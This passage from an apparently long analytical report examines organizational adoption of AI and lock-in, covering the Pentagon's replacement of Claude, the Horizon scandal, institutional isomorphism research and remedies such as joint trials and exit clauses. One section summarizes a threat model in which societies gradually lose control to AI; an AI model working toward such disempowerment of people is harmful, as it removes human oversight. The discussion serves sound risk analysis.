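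If these statements are right, the removal took a little over seven months, which was longer than ordered but much faster than the most pessimistic forecasts. This counts against the idea that a deeply embedded model is nearly impossible to remove. The removal may have been faster partly because language models accept instructions in ordinary language, so a new model can often take over an old one's tasks after some rewriting of its instructions. The Pentagon also had to test each new version of Claude before using it, so it already had people who knew how to evaluate a replacement. But few organizations could match its other advantages, which were an order from the president, a very large budget and several rich companies eager for the work.

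The Pentagon also never tried to do without AI. It replaced one supplier's model with others and kept Maven, the platform around them. Michael thought the department's mistake had been to rely on a single model, and the remedy was to buy more of them. During the transition, one official told Vincent about an order that staff run every product through AI at least once before bringing it in. That official's office, at least, seems to have begun requiring the use of AI just as the department was removing its best-known model.

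Even the ban on Anthropic was incomplete. A ban can remove a system quickly while people still have the same reasons for wanting it. The court noted news reports from around April that NASA and the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model. NASA had cut off at least some access to the company's services only weeks before.

The case therefore shows that an organization can replace a vendor, but not whether it could replace AI itself. It also provides little evidence about what happens when a system fails, because the Pentagon did not remove Claude for performing badly.

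### Horizon

The British Post Office kept a faulty accounting system for years while the system ruined people who used it. The Post Office began installing Horizon, supplied by the computer company Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Independent subpostmasters ran most of these branches and were liable for missing money. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon data. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

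Horizon was conventional software, and an engineer could in principle trace each of its errors. But subpostmasters could not see enough of the underlying records to find out where a shortfall came from. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors, and its staff could alter branch accounts remotely, though the Post Office denied for years that they could. The system was therefore opaque to subpostmasters mainly because of secrecy. The supplier of a large AI model might be unable to explain an error even if it wanted to.

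The law made this secrecy more damaging. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament removed this requirement, which the Law Commission had considered too burdensome. Courts then went back to presuming that a computer worked unless there was evidence otherwise. The presumption saves much time in ordinary cases, but a subpostmaster needed evidence that only the Post Office and Fujitsu had to challenge it. Each conviction also gave the Post Office another reason to believe in Horizon, even though the courts had relied on Horizon to convict.

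Evidence against Horizon accumulated slowly. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and Alan Bates, who had lost a branch in a dispute over shortfalls, helped found a campaign group that year. In 2012 the Post Office hired independent investigators. They raised serious concerns, and the Post Office ended their work in 2015. A lawsuit by 555 claimants finally discredited the official account. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls, and compared the Post Office's denials to "maintaining that the earth is flat". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. In January 2024 a television drama made the scandal a national issue, and that May Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more.

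The Post Office continued to depend on Horizon after people stopped believing that it was reliable. That false belief lasted about twenty years and caused most of the harm. By 2025, what had gone wrong was public knowledge and the Post Office had corrected many of the faults, but it was still running its branches on the system. It needed software to run thousands of branches, and delays and rising costs had disrupted its plans for a replacement.

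Parts of this could happen again with AI. An agency that treats an AI system's output as correct until someone disproves it puts the burden of proof on the people with the least access to the system. The subpostmasters at least knew that Horizon was involved and could compare their experiences, unlike job applicants who never learn that software rejected them.

### When the public learns of the dependence

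Public opposition could make a government abandon a system that its own staff take for granted. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a UK survey experiment on how people respond to such dependence. Participants read short descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits or bail assessments, in which either people provided the service or AI did so efficiently. Other versions highlighted problems with the AI, such as cases in which officials could not understand its decisions, citizens had no good way to challenge them, or the government had come to depend on it and could not easily go back.

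Descriptions of efficient AI increased trust in government but made participants feel that citizens had less control. Descriptions that stressed the problems sharply reduced both trust and perceived control in all three areas of government. Participants who learned of these risks were also less willing to support wider use of AI. Wuttke and colleagues call the pattern "failure by success" because a system that works well at first encourages governments to use it more, and the loss of control becomes apparent only later.

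The experiment measured reactions to a description of dependence, which may be stronger than reactions to real dependence. Participants might have reacted similarly to an irreversible contract with a private company, because hearing that a government cannot reverse a decision is bad news about any technology. Outside an experiment, many people will never hear that their tax office has lost the ability to work without AI. If people see the benefits from the start but not the dependence, their support may help a system become entrenched, and they may turn against it only when leaving has become expensive. Voters, like managers, would then face Collingridge's dilemma because they learned of the dependence too late.

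### From organizations to societies

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend the worry about dependence to whole societies. They argue that people could lose control of their future through many separate decisions to let AI do more of the work, even if no system attempts the kind of seizure of power found in many accounts of catastrophic AI risk.

People can vote, strike or stop buying a product, but Kulveit and colleagues think economies, governments and cultures also serve human interests because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A ruler whose soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd may have to give way. If AI can do this work more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue,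 which depend less on taxing their citizens. That may be one reason some of these states are less responsive to the public.

Competition then makes it hard to stop relying on AI. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose business to one that does not, and a country that slows down may fear falling behind its rivals. Changes in one area also affect the others. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying, governments can use AI to influence public debate, and people who rely on AI for information may become less able to notice that they have lost influence. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could eventually become irreversible, even if each AI system did roughly what its operator asked.

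Much the same mechanisms apply to a society's dependence on AI as to a single organization's, but extending the claim to a society needs further argument. The Pentagon could replace Claude because other suppliers were available, and an accounting company that has lost a skill can hire somebody who still has it. These alternatives exist because other organizations have made different choices, so they disappear only if nearly all organizations become dependent in the same way at about the same time. The pressures that make organizations alike give some reason to expect this, but the evidence from particular agencies and firms doesn't show it happening on that scale.

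People can also hand over work without losing control. Shareholders rarely understand how their companies operate, yet they can replace the management, and they receive dividends without doing any of the work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that shareholders depend on courts and governments to enforce their rights, and that those institutions might also stop needing people. The strength of this answer depends on why governments respect rights. Democracies pay pensions to people who no longer work or fight, which suggests that governments respect rights partly because of laws and moral beliefs. But pensioners can vote, and they live among working people who expect to grow old, so their treatment may not show how a state would treat a population it did not need at all.

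Gradual change should also give people time to notice problems and respond. If AI systems reliably followed their users' wishes, people could even ask them for warnings and help agreeing on limits. This seems to be the most important weakness in gradual scenarios, which require people to keep losing influence for years while they still have enough to object. Kulveit and colleagues' best reply is that noticing a race does not stop it. Each company's AI could correctly advise that everyone would be better off slowing down, but that the company would lose customers if it slowed down alone.

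The Pentagon's experience partly supports both sides. Elected and appointed officials decided to remove a model during a war effort, against the wishes of many of its users, and apparently did so within months, so humans still had authority over the system. But the officials used that authority to install several other AI models, partly because they expected every future conflict to involve more AI.

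## How well does the evidence fit the theory?

When two hospitals buy the same AI system, one may be copying the other, or both may have independently chosen it to solve the same problem. A list of adopters would look the same in either case. To find out whether organizations adopt AI for legitimacy or because it helps them, researchers need cases where the two explanations predict different outcomes.

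### Four predictions

| Question | If organizations want legitimacy | If organizations want better results |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts late? | Organizations of every kind, whatever their technical need | Whichever of the remaining organizations have most to gain |
| What if no gains appear? | They keep the system while peers and authorities approve of it | They change or drop it after a fair trial |
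| Do public bodies differ from firms? | They respond more strongly to pressure, since they share superiors and rarely have a clear measure of success | Only as far as their work differs |
| What if nobody can judge the system? | They copy others more | They wait, run trials or look for other users' results |

The prediction about late adopters needs a careful test, because they may have less technical need than early adopters even if no organization cares about legitimacy. Suppose a tool would save ten hospitals different amounts, from $10,000 to $100,000 a year in steps of $10,000. Its annual price starts at $95,000 and falls by $10,000 each year. If each hospital buys once its savings exceed the price, regardless of what the others do, the one that would save the most buys first and the one that would save the least buys last. A better test is whether need determines which of the organizations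 that have not yet adopted will adopt next. It does in this example, but it would not if the hospitals were buying for legitimacy.

### Early and late adopters

Tolbert and Zucker's 1983 study of civil-service reform comes close to this stricter test. Across 167 American cities, a city's traits predicted adoption before 1915 but not later adoption. Cities adopted civil service quickly in states that required it and slowly in other states, where city traits mattered less over time. This comparison helps to separate legal compulsion from a gradual change in what people expected of a city government.

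Later research makes the fading less certain. *Urban Armageddon or Politics as Usual?* covers 252 cities from 1900 to 1940 and concludes that the traits of cities and states, including a city's size, share of foreign-born residents and election rules, largely determined when and where reform occurred. The findings may still be compatible, since an average over forty years can hide an effect that was strong at first and weak later.

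Some cities may also have adopted civil service because firefighters wanted rules that stopped politicians from dismissing them, a motive that neither efficiency nor legitimacy covers. Cities where firefighters had organized early were more likely to adopt it. With AI, the people with something to gain might be vendors, or managers whose careers depend on a successful launch.

James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell (1997) improved on the two-stage design by looking at what organizations adopted as well as when. They studied total quality management, a set of methods for continually improving work, in more than 2,700 American hospitals. Early adopters tended to choose and adjust the methods to suit their needs and gained efficiency, while later adopters tended to take the standard version and gained legitimacy. Contact with other hospitals helped early adopters to customize their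 programmes but encouraged later ones to conform.

This partly answers the objection that late adopters may have learned from early ones that a practice works, because a hospital that had learned this would still have good reason to fit the practice to its own wards. Researchers could use the same design for AI by checking whether late adopters of Epic's second sepsis model worked out their own alert threshold or took one from a neighbouring hospital. The model would suit this test well because the threshold that caught a given share of cases differed so much between hospitals.

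### What 51 studies found

In their 2007 meta-analysis, Heugens and Lander statistically combined 234 effect sizes from 51 studies. Of these, 184 concerned the link between institutional pressure and isomorphism, and 50 concerned performance.

| Pressure | Effect sizes | Mean correlation with isomorphism | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coercive | 56 | .07 | 0.5% |
| Mimetic | 89 | .09 | 0.8% |
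| Normative | 39 | .10 | 1.0% |

These correlations are very small on a scale that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose half the organizations in a group face strong mimetic pressure, the other half face weak pressure, and half of the whole group adopts a practice. With a correlation of .09, about 54.5% of those under strong pressure would adopt it, compared with 45.5% of the others. A researcher would need data on nearly 1,000 organizations to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

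The pressures could still be strong even though the correlations are small, because a correlation reflects only differences between organizations. If a budget office sends the same order to 24 agencies and they all obey, the order has had a large effect, but a correlation cannot show it because every agency faced the same pressure. The theory is mainly about pressures that whole fields share, so these studies may miss much of what it describes. Crude measures would also make the effects look smaller, although Heugens and Lander tried to correct for this.

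All three averages were statistically distinguishable from zero. Only the mimetic effect generalized, meaning that the range containing most of the underlying effects (the 80% credibility interval) lay entirely above zero. For coercive and normative pressure, this range included zero, so in some settings the pressure may have made no difference or even made organizations less alike. By Heugens and Lander's own figures, mimetic pressure has the most consistent effect and normative pressure has a slightly higher average, although they describe mimetic pressure as the strongest of the three.

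Frequency imitation, or copying what is common, accounted for much of the mimetic effect. Copying prominent organizations or good outcomes was more weakly linked to isomorphism. This pattern would be expected if organizations follow the crowd without learning much from it. But it would also appear if a practice became cheaper or better over time, since more organizations would then adopt it for reasons unrelated to copying.

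The meta-analysis supports the prediction about public bodies, as the link between pressure and isomorphism was stronger for them than for private organizations. The link was also weaker in the United States than elsewhere, which matters because so much of the evidence on AI is American. Studies that measured organizations at a single point in time found larger effects than those that followed them over time. Heugens and Lander suggest that organizations may become more similar in episodes and later become less similar.

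More recent studies also reported larger effects. Heugens and Lander suspect that null results became harder to publish as the theory became established. To check, they compared published and unpublished studies, and found that 60% of tests in the published studies supported the theory, against 55% in the unpublished ones. But only four of the 51 studies were unpublished, so this is weak evidence against publication bias.

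The average correlation for performance was .23, considerably higher than for any of the pressures. In the 2007 results, the benefits of conforming were mostly symbolic, such as a better reputation, and the evidence for substantive benefits was mixed. Heugens and Lander (2009), in *Structure! Agency! (And Other Quarrels)*, concluded instead that conformity improved both symbolic and substantive performance. They also concluded that social structure had a weak influence on organizations.

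The 2009 result could count against the institutional account, because organizations that do better after adopting a common practice may have adopted it because they expected it to help. But the substantive benefits in the 2007 analysis included lower compliance costs and higher stock-market values, and an organization can get both from approval alone. For example, investors may pay more for a company because it has a fashionable AI strategy. A better test would use outcomes that approval can't easily affect, such as the number of cancers a hospital misses.

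### Too much attention to imitation

Mark Mizruchi and Lisa Fein argued in 1999 that researchers who used DiMaggio and Powell's theory paid disproportionate attention to imitation. The meta-analysis has the same imbalance, since nearly half of its 184 effect sizes for institutional pressure concern mimetic pressure. This may be partly because a researcher who knows when each organization adopted a practice can count the earlier adopters, whereas measuring a funder's threats or a profession's expectations takes more work.

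This can lead researchers to mistake coercion for copying. Suppose a ministry tells 20 agencies to adopt a chatbot within a year, and they do so one after another. Each new adoption will follow a larger number of earlier ones, so a researcher who has only the dates will see what looks like imitation. Researchers could easily misread the American federal government's AI purchases since 2025 in this way.

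Beckert, in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (2010), instead criticizes researchers for concentrating on how institutions grow alike and neglecting how they grow apart. He argues that the same forces can produce both. For example, the United States used its power to impose democratic reforms on Germany and Japan after the Second World War, while colonial rulers used theirs to give colonies deliberately different institutions from those at home. Even a ruler who wants uniformity may fail, because established institutions resist change or too few local people support the new model. Beckert does not blame DiMaggio and Powell for the neglect, since they never claimed that convergence was more common than divergence.

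A large bank might similarly press its suppliers to use AI while trying to keep its own best tools from competitors. Its power would make suppliers more alike but leave rival banks different from it. Using institutional pressure to explain both convergence and divergence makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because no result counts against it unless researchers specify beforehand when to expect each. Beckert accepts this and regards identifying those conditions as the main theoretical task.

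### A survey of Canadian public servants

Madan and Ashok (2025), in *Making sense of AI benefits*, tested the theory on AI in Canadian public administration. Between April and June 2022, they surveyed people involved in digital projects at the federal, provincial and municipal levels and received 272 usable responses. They also interviewed 38 people. The study covered machine learning and language processing as they were before ChatGPT appeared that November.

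Respondents rated how much various pressures drove their organization to adopt new technology, and how much they thought AI would help the organization. Madan and Ashok then estimated how strongly each pressure was associated with the perceived benefits. A coefficient of 0.2 means an organization one standard deviation higher on a pressure rated the benefits about 0.2 standard deviations higher.

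| Source of pressure | Coefficient for perceived benefits | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' demands for better services | 0.208 | Yes |
| Politicians and oversight bodies | 0.017 | No |
| Mimetic pressure | 0.066 | No |
| Normative pressure | 0.060 | No |
| Consultants, directly | 0.042 | No |

These pressures, together with factors such as an organization's size and whether it already used AI, explained about 19% of the variation in perceived benefits. Madan and Ashok conclude that demand for better services drove interest in AI at this early stage more than enthusiasm for the technology did.

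The significant result fits the rival explanation at least as well as the institutional one. Madan and Ashok classify citizens' demands as a coercive pressure because a public body needs public support. But an organization that adopts AI because its users want faster service is also trying to do its job better.

The weak result for imitation is only limited evidence against the theory. The survey measured mimetic pressure by asking whether competition, economic change and population change drove the adoption of new technology, and none of these is quite the same as copying a peer. The sample was also too small to reliably detect an effect of the size that past research on the theory suggests. If the true coefficient were 0.09, the same number as the average correlation in the meta-analysis, a survey this precise would have had only about a one-in-five chance of finding it statistically significant.

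The larger problem is that this survey measures perceived benefit rather than adoption. If an agency bought an AI system because every other agency had one, but privately expected little from it, the survey would record no effect of imitation.

The interviews are more informative about copying. Interviewees described chief information officers competing to adopt the latest technology, and senior officials who read about AI in magazines and wanted it too. One interviewee attributed this to "hype." But most thought such pressure was weak, mainly because few public bodies could yet show that AI had been valuable to them. They also reported no direct political pressure to use AI, and one said politicians saw it as risky. By 2025 the political position had changed completely, at least in the United States.

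Consultants were associated with all the other pressures, with coefficients of about 0.3 for political, mimetic and normative pressure and 0.13 for citizens' demands. Madan and Ashok conclude that consultants affected perceived benefits entirely through citizens' demands, but that route accounts for only about 0.03 (0.129 × 0.208) of the total effect of 0.113, which was only marginally significant. Consultants may have created the pressures, but organizations that already felt under pressure may also have hired more consultants.

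The two-stage theory is consistent with all of this, because in 2022 there were few successful peers to copy. But that also makes the theory a little too easy to support, since weak copying early on and strong copying later would both count in its favour. Repeating the survey now would be a fairer test, because there are many more adopters to imitate. If the theory is right, mimetic pressure should be clearly stronger than in 2022, and technical need should explain less.

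### What firms do with AI after buying it

Ceremonial adoption should be visible in how much people use a system. If a company bought AI mainly to be seen with it, use might stay low or fall after the announcement.

At companies that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, the opposite happened. *How Organizations Use AI*, published in August 2026, reports that the total text the product generated rose about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose nearly fourfold among organizations that had adopted the product by June 2025, so about half of the total growth came from existing customers using it more. Customers used it for many kinds of work, most commonly writing, communication and bringing information together. Early-career employees sent many more messages than senior ones.

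This is good evidence that most of these purchases were not just for show, but weaker evidence that the product was worth buying. Newer models may write longer answers, which would increase the amount of text without increasing useful work. Some employers also track how much their staff use AI, so staff may use it heavily partly because they are expected to. The researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors, though only OpenAI could have supplied such detailed records.

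The pattern of adoption fits both explanations. Among American public companies, adopters were larger and more valuable than non-adopters, and spent relatively more on research and on selling and administration. Such companies probably have more uses for AI and more people who can make it work. They are also more visible to investors and journalists, who might expect them to use it. The comparison may understate the differences, because some of the 11,784 companies counted as non-adopters could have used another supplier's AI.

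OpenAI's records could support a version of Tolbert and Zucker's test, since they include adoption dates from January 2024 onwards. If usefulness drives adoption, companies with more work suited to AI should keep adopting before others. If legitimacy is taking over, the traits that distinguished the adopters of 2024 should become worse at predicting which of the remaining companies adopts next. Size would be a poor measure of need, because it also affects visibility. The share of a company's staff who write or program for a living would be better.

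### Spending without the expected savings

In October 2026 the research firm Gartner released figures that seem to support the prediction that adoption persists without measured gains. According to TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026), 85% of companies planned to spend more on AI the next year, although almost four in ten were already over budget. The article also reports that 77% of board members expected AI to deliver productivity and cost savings. If the 3% getting cost savings and the 85% planning to spend more are shares of the same group of organizations, at least 82% planned to spend more without getting cost savings.

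But the 3% figure is easy to misread. Kelly (2026) reports in *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’* that these companies achieved their "desired cost savings" through productivity gains, so a company that hoped to cut costs by 20% and managed 10% would be among the other 97%. TechSpot first describes the 3% as exceeding their targets, then makes the much stronger claim that the rest could not achieve savings through productivity alone. TechSpot also cites PwC's January 2026 survey of 4,454 chief executives, in which 56% had seen no cost or revenue benefits from AI, which implies that a large minority had seen some.

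AI can also save time without saving money. Suppose it saves each of a company's 1,000 employees two hours a week. Those 2,000 hours equal the work of 50 full-time employees, but the wage bill stays the same unless the company employs fewer people. The benefit might appear as better work, faster replies or longer breaks. HCAMag's *Employers warned* reports that 19% of employees in a Gartner survey in early 2026 had saved no time with AI, so a lack of time savings can hardly be the main reason so few companies reached their savings targets. How employees used the saved time may matter more. TechSpot reports that only 21% of it went to more innovative work.

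People who think AI is useful also reply that gains come late because organizations first have to change how they work. Gartner (2025) surveyed 1,973 managers in July 2025 and found that business units that redesigned their work were twice as likely to exceed their revenue goals as those that just deployed AI and encouraged people to use it. Well-run units may be better at both redesigning work and meeting goals, so the redesign may not explain the whole difference. But the argument is plausible, and Wang found a similar delay with earlier technologies.

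A delay can explain disappointing results only for a limited time. In October 2025, 88% of human-resources leaders told Gartner (2025) that their organizations had not realized significant business value from AI tools. The 2026 figures measure something different, so they do not show whether results had improved. If most organizations keep increasing their budgets but still report little value after several years of reorganizing, usefulness will become a much less convincing explanation.

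Some organizations may be unable to respond to results. In Gartner's survey of 297 chief human-resources officers, 78% said that their leaders did not agree on where AI creates value. Another Gartner survey found that about 11% of organizations did not know what their own function had spent on AI in 2025, and without the cost they cannot know the return. DiMaggio and Powell expected organizations to copy each other when goals are ambiguous, so this confusion fits their theory, but it is also common when a technology is new and changing quickly.

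Surveys like these can't settle the matter because they report totals. A better study would follow individual organizations to see whether each one's spending depends on its own earlier results. If those with poor results cut back while those with good results expand, usefulness explains the pattern well, even if total spending keeps rising. If both groups increase spending equally, something else is sustaining the growth.

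### Firms and workers that hold back

Some people think companies are adopting AI too slowly, which would be surprising if they were all rushing to copy one another. *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents a commentary by Ryan McManus, who advises company boards on AI and leads the New York chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors. McManus blames a shortage of skilled people, excessive caution and self-protection, and warns that competitors will not wait. AI was the top issue on the board's agenda for 65% of directors in a survey he cites, but only 29% of leaders said their boards had the right expertise to advise on using it.

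McManus's business depends on companies wanting to adopt AI, and his evidence that they are adopting it too slowly is weak. Slow adoption is a problem only if faster adopters do better, and he gives no figures on whether they do. His warning is also an example of the pressure the theory describes, since it comes from a prominent member of a professional association and appeals to what competitors will do.

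His main example is more useful than the general argument. Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras, along with automated quality systems meant to replace veteran engineers. The systems did not produce the quality Ford wanted, so the company rehired experienced engineers to train the systems and teach younger staff. It later returned to the top of the J.D. Power quality rankings. Ford had adopted AI before understanding its limits, as institutional theorists might expect, but it changed course when results were poor. As Meyer and Rowan would expect, changing course is easier for a car maker than for most organizations, because customers notice defects and other firms publish quality rankings.

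Workers may also avoid AI when it would help them. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested this by hiring 450 American freelancers in July 2025 to categorize images. Each worker gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change the answer. An evaluator's ratings determined which 30% would be offered more work at double the pay. The evaluator saw how accurate each worker was and, for some workers, also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

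Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when their reliance on AI was private and 26.2% when the evaluator could see it, and their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. They had been told that evaluators would judge them on expected accuracy in the same AI-assisted task, so avoiding the AI hurt them on the measure that was supposed to count. The effect persisted when they were told that the evaluator already knew about their good records. They seem to have feared that relying on AI would make them look unsure of their own judgment.

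The workers had some reason to worry. Almog later rehired some of them to rate others, and paid each rater according to the accuracy of the worker they were matched with. On average, raters penalized workers slightly more for using the AI's advice three extra times than for giving one wrong answer.

The experiment supports one of the theory's basic assumptions, that people will accept worse results to look competent. But here, wanting to look competent led people to use AI less. An executive might buy AI to look modern while employees avoid using it because they want to seem capable. The freelancers did a single simple task, though, and the effect could be smaller or reversed in a company that promotes people for using AI.

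### Predictions that still need testing

Each prediction has some support from research on other practices, but the evidence on AI is much thinner. It is partly too early to test what the theory predicts about late adopters, because many organizations have yet to adopt AI in any serious way. The term "AI" also covers so many products that a company may be an early adopter of one and a late adopter of another. A study of a single product, such as a sepsis model or a benefits-screening tool, would avoid this second problem.

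The evidence that public bodies respond more to pressure comes from the 2007 meta-analysis, which predates current AI systems. The prediction is about why organizations adopt AI, so a large number of AI users in government would not confirm it. A public body under pressure to be cautious, for example, should adopt less. A good test would compare public and private hospitals that treat similar patients and could buy the same tool. If the prediction is right, the public hospitals' choices should depend more on what regulators and peers do and less on how well the tool performs locally.

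The prediction that opacity increases copying is the most important for AI and has the least direct support. Madan and Ashok did not measure how much respondents could find out about a system, and a study of ChatGPT alone cannot compare a system that buyers can check with one that they cannot. The closest evidence is Haunschild's finding that companies choosing an investment bank paid more attention to how many others used it when quality was hard to judge. This finding makes the prediction worth testing, but banks and AI systems are too different for it to replace a test on AI.

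An experiment could test fairly cheaply whether opacity makes organizations more likely to follow their peers. Researchers could ask procurement officers whether they would buy an AI system, and randomly vary whether the officers see reliable results from a trial on their own cases and whether they learn that most similar agencies have bought it. If news about other agencies raised the share who would buy from 40% to 45% among officers with trial results, and from 40% to 60% among those without, opacity would have increased the effect of peers' choices by 15 percentage points.

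Even that result would not prove that the officers wanted legitimacy, because careful buyers also follow others when they lack evidence of their own. The researchers could then separate these motives by telling the officers that the other agencies had bought the system without testing it. Only the officers who had been trying to learn from those agencies should lose interest.

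## What could slow adoption or keep it reversible?

A remedy has to address the reason an organization adopted or kept a system. Published trial results may help a hospital that copies its neighbours because it lacks evidence, but they do little for one whose funder requires AI or whose staff can no longer work without it. Much of the evidence on possible remedies comes from medicine, education and aviation, where people have tried them for longer.

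### Testing before peers' choices are visible

Agencies that pool the results of independent trials make far fewer mistakes than agencies that rely on watching what others buy. To keep the trials independent, each agency has to run its own before any of them knows what the others have chosen. For example, ten housing agencies could agree to test a screening tool during the same three months, each on its own past applications, and to announce no purchase until all ten had shared their results.

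An experiment by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) suggests how much it matters whether people can see what others choose. More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to unknown songs and download them. Some chose independently. The others were divided into eight groups and saw how often earlier visitors in their group had downloaded each song. When people could see the counts, the hits became bigger but harder to predict, and a song that did well in one group might do poorly in another. Quality still counted, since the best songs rarely failed completely. Hospitals choose software more carefully than people choose songs, but software is also harder to judge from a short trial.

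Joint trials delay the agencies by a few months. Vendors may also refuse to take part, because they benefit from announcing well-known customers early. And the arrangement fails if all ten agencies use a test the vendor designed.

A register of pilots would address a different problem, the tendency to publicize successes and forget failures. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of treatments for heart disease and related conditions. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, whose researchers had registered that outcome in advance, only two did. Better ordinary care may explain part of the fall. Still, an agency that has registered a pilot's aim as reducing wrong decisions will find it harder to call the pilot a success on the grounds that staff enjoyed using the tool.

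Incident registers help people learn how systems fail, but they are a poor guide to how often. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found that 94% of side effects went unreported in the median study. A popular system will also attract more reports than an obscure one that fails more often. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, makes a similar point about press coverage of AI incidents, which can give early warning but does not measure harm. People also need protection if they report their own mistakes. Pilots in the United States can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they promptly report it to a confidential system run by NASA. Caseworkers whose managers reward them for using AI might need similar protection before they would report its errors.

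### Paying for tests instead of deployments

Governments could replace some mandates to adopt AI with mandates to test it. Suppose a system would bring an agency a benefit *B* at a cost *C*, and only agencies that deploy it receive a grant *G*. The agency gains by deploying when *B* + *G* > *C*, which can happen even when *B* < *C*. If the agency gets the same grant for running a trial and publishing the result, whether or not it then deploys the system, the grant no longer affects that decision and the agency deploys only when *B* > *C*.

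The US Department of Education did something close to this from 2010 with its Investing in Innovation Fund, which required grant recipients to pay for an independent evaluation. A 2018 summary of 67 evaluations found that only 12 of the projects had improved students' achievement. Some evaluations were too weak to detect a benefit, so the true number may be higher. But without the evaluations, people would probably have assumed that many of the other projects had worked.

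The obvious cost is that the public pays for trials that lead to nothing, which a minister may find hard to defend. The more likely failure is that an agency runs an easy trial, collects the money and buys the system it wanted anyway. The funder can make this harder by choosing which outcome the trial measures and having another body assess it. The funder can do less about a department head who still expects to see AI in use.

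### Evidence thresholds and liability

A profession can require a certain standard of evidence before it accepts a tool. In 2021 Karoline Freeman and colleagues reviewed the evidence on AI in breast screening for the committee that advises the UK's governments. In the studies that compared AI systems with radiologists on past images, 34 of 36 systems were less accurate than a single radiologist. The reviewers judged the evidence too weak to support using AI in screening programmes. In February 2025 the government announced a trial with nearly 700,000 women. The standard had turned some of the demand for AI into demand for a trial, although British women may have waited longer for a useful tool as a result. Such standards also work less well for products that change every few months, because a long trial may test a version that is no longer sold.

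Liability makes an organization pay for harm it would otherwise ignore. An agency may keep a faulty system because replacing it would cost more than the agency itself would save. If the agency had to compensate applicants the system wrongly rejected, replacing the system could become cheaper than keeping it.

This depends on applicants finding out what happened and proving it. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and let courts presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But they cover harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so they will not help someone who was wrongly refused a benefit.

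Fear of liability can also encourage people to follow AI. Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose patient had been harmed. When an AI system had recommended standard treatment, the participants thought better of a doctor who accepted the advice than of one who rejected it. A hospital might therefore keep a system partly as protection against lawsuits.

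### Keeping a way out

Staged approval lets an organization use a system on a small scale while it collects evidence. Drug regulators have long done this, with mixed results. Ian Liu and colleagues (2024) looked at 46 uses of cancer drugs that the US regulator had approved on preliminary evidence at least five years earlier. Later trials had confirmed a benefit for 20 of them, yet the regulator had given full approval to 29. Ten others had been withdrawn, which would probably have been harder if the first approval had been permanent. Provisional approval seems worth having, but somebody has to resist the tendency to make it permanent.

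Contracts that expire unless someone makes a case for renewal have a similar weakness. In the 1970s and early 1980s, most American states passed sunset laws, under which certain agencies would close unless the legislature renewed them. Several states later repealed or suspended these laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and legislators rarely closed anything important. Giving the renewal decision to someone who did not approve the original purchase may help. Barry Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that they were more likely to recognize bad loans after senior managers left.

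Portable data and a second supplier make it cheaper to replace an AI system. Suppose these precautions cost an agency $50,000 a year and reduce the cost of replacing a system after three years from $2 million to $700,000. If the agency then discovers faults that would cost it $1.5 million over the next five years, it can save $800,000 by switching. Without the precautions, switching would cost more than the faults. The precautions will have cost $150,000, so they are worth buying if the chance of such a discovery is above about 19%. The agency might reasonably decide against them for a system with a good record elsewhere. It should also check that the second supplier isn't selling the same underlying model under another name.

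Of these measures, regular practice without the AI system may reduce output the least. Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined the results of 53 articles and found that people lost more skill the longer they went without using it, and that mental skills faded more than physical ones. If caseworkers in a benefits office handle 18 files a day with AI and 12 without it, one unaided day in a month of 21 working days would reduce each caseworker's output by six files out of 378, or less than 2%. The main danger is that managers will cancel practice days whenever the office is busy. New staff would also need to be taught how to do the work without AI before they could practise it.

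### American rules on buying AI

The White House budget office (OMB) addressed dependence on vendors in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-22. It issued M-25-22 on the same day as M-25-21, which urged agencies to adopt more AI. M-25-22 applies to contracts that agencies put out for bids from 30 September 2025 and to existing contracts that they renew after that date. Including renewals matters because that is when an agency can most easily ask for better terms.

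| Stage | What an agency has to do | How binding it is |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Test the products on offer | Must, as far as practicable |
| Contract | Include protection against lock-in, such as portable data and models | Must, where applicable |
| Contract | Secure the right to evaluate the system regularly | Must, where applicable |
| Updates | Require new versions to meet a standard, or return to the old version | Encouraged |
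| Use | Set criteria for ending use of the system | Should, where practicable |
| End of contract | Plan the transfer of data with the vendor | Should |

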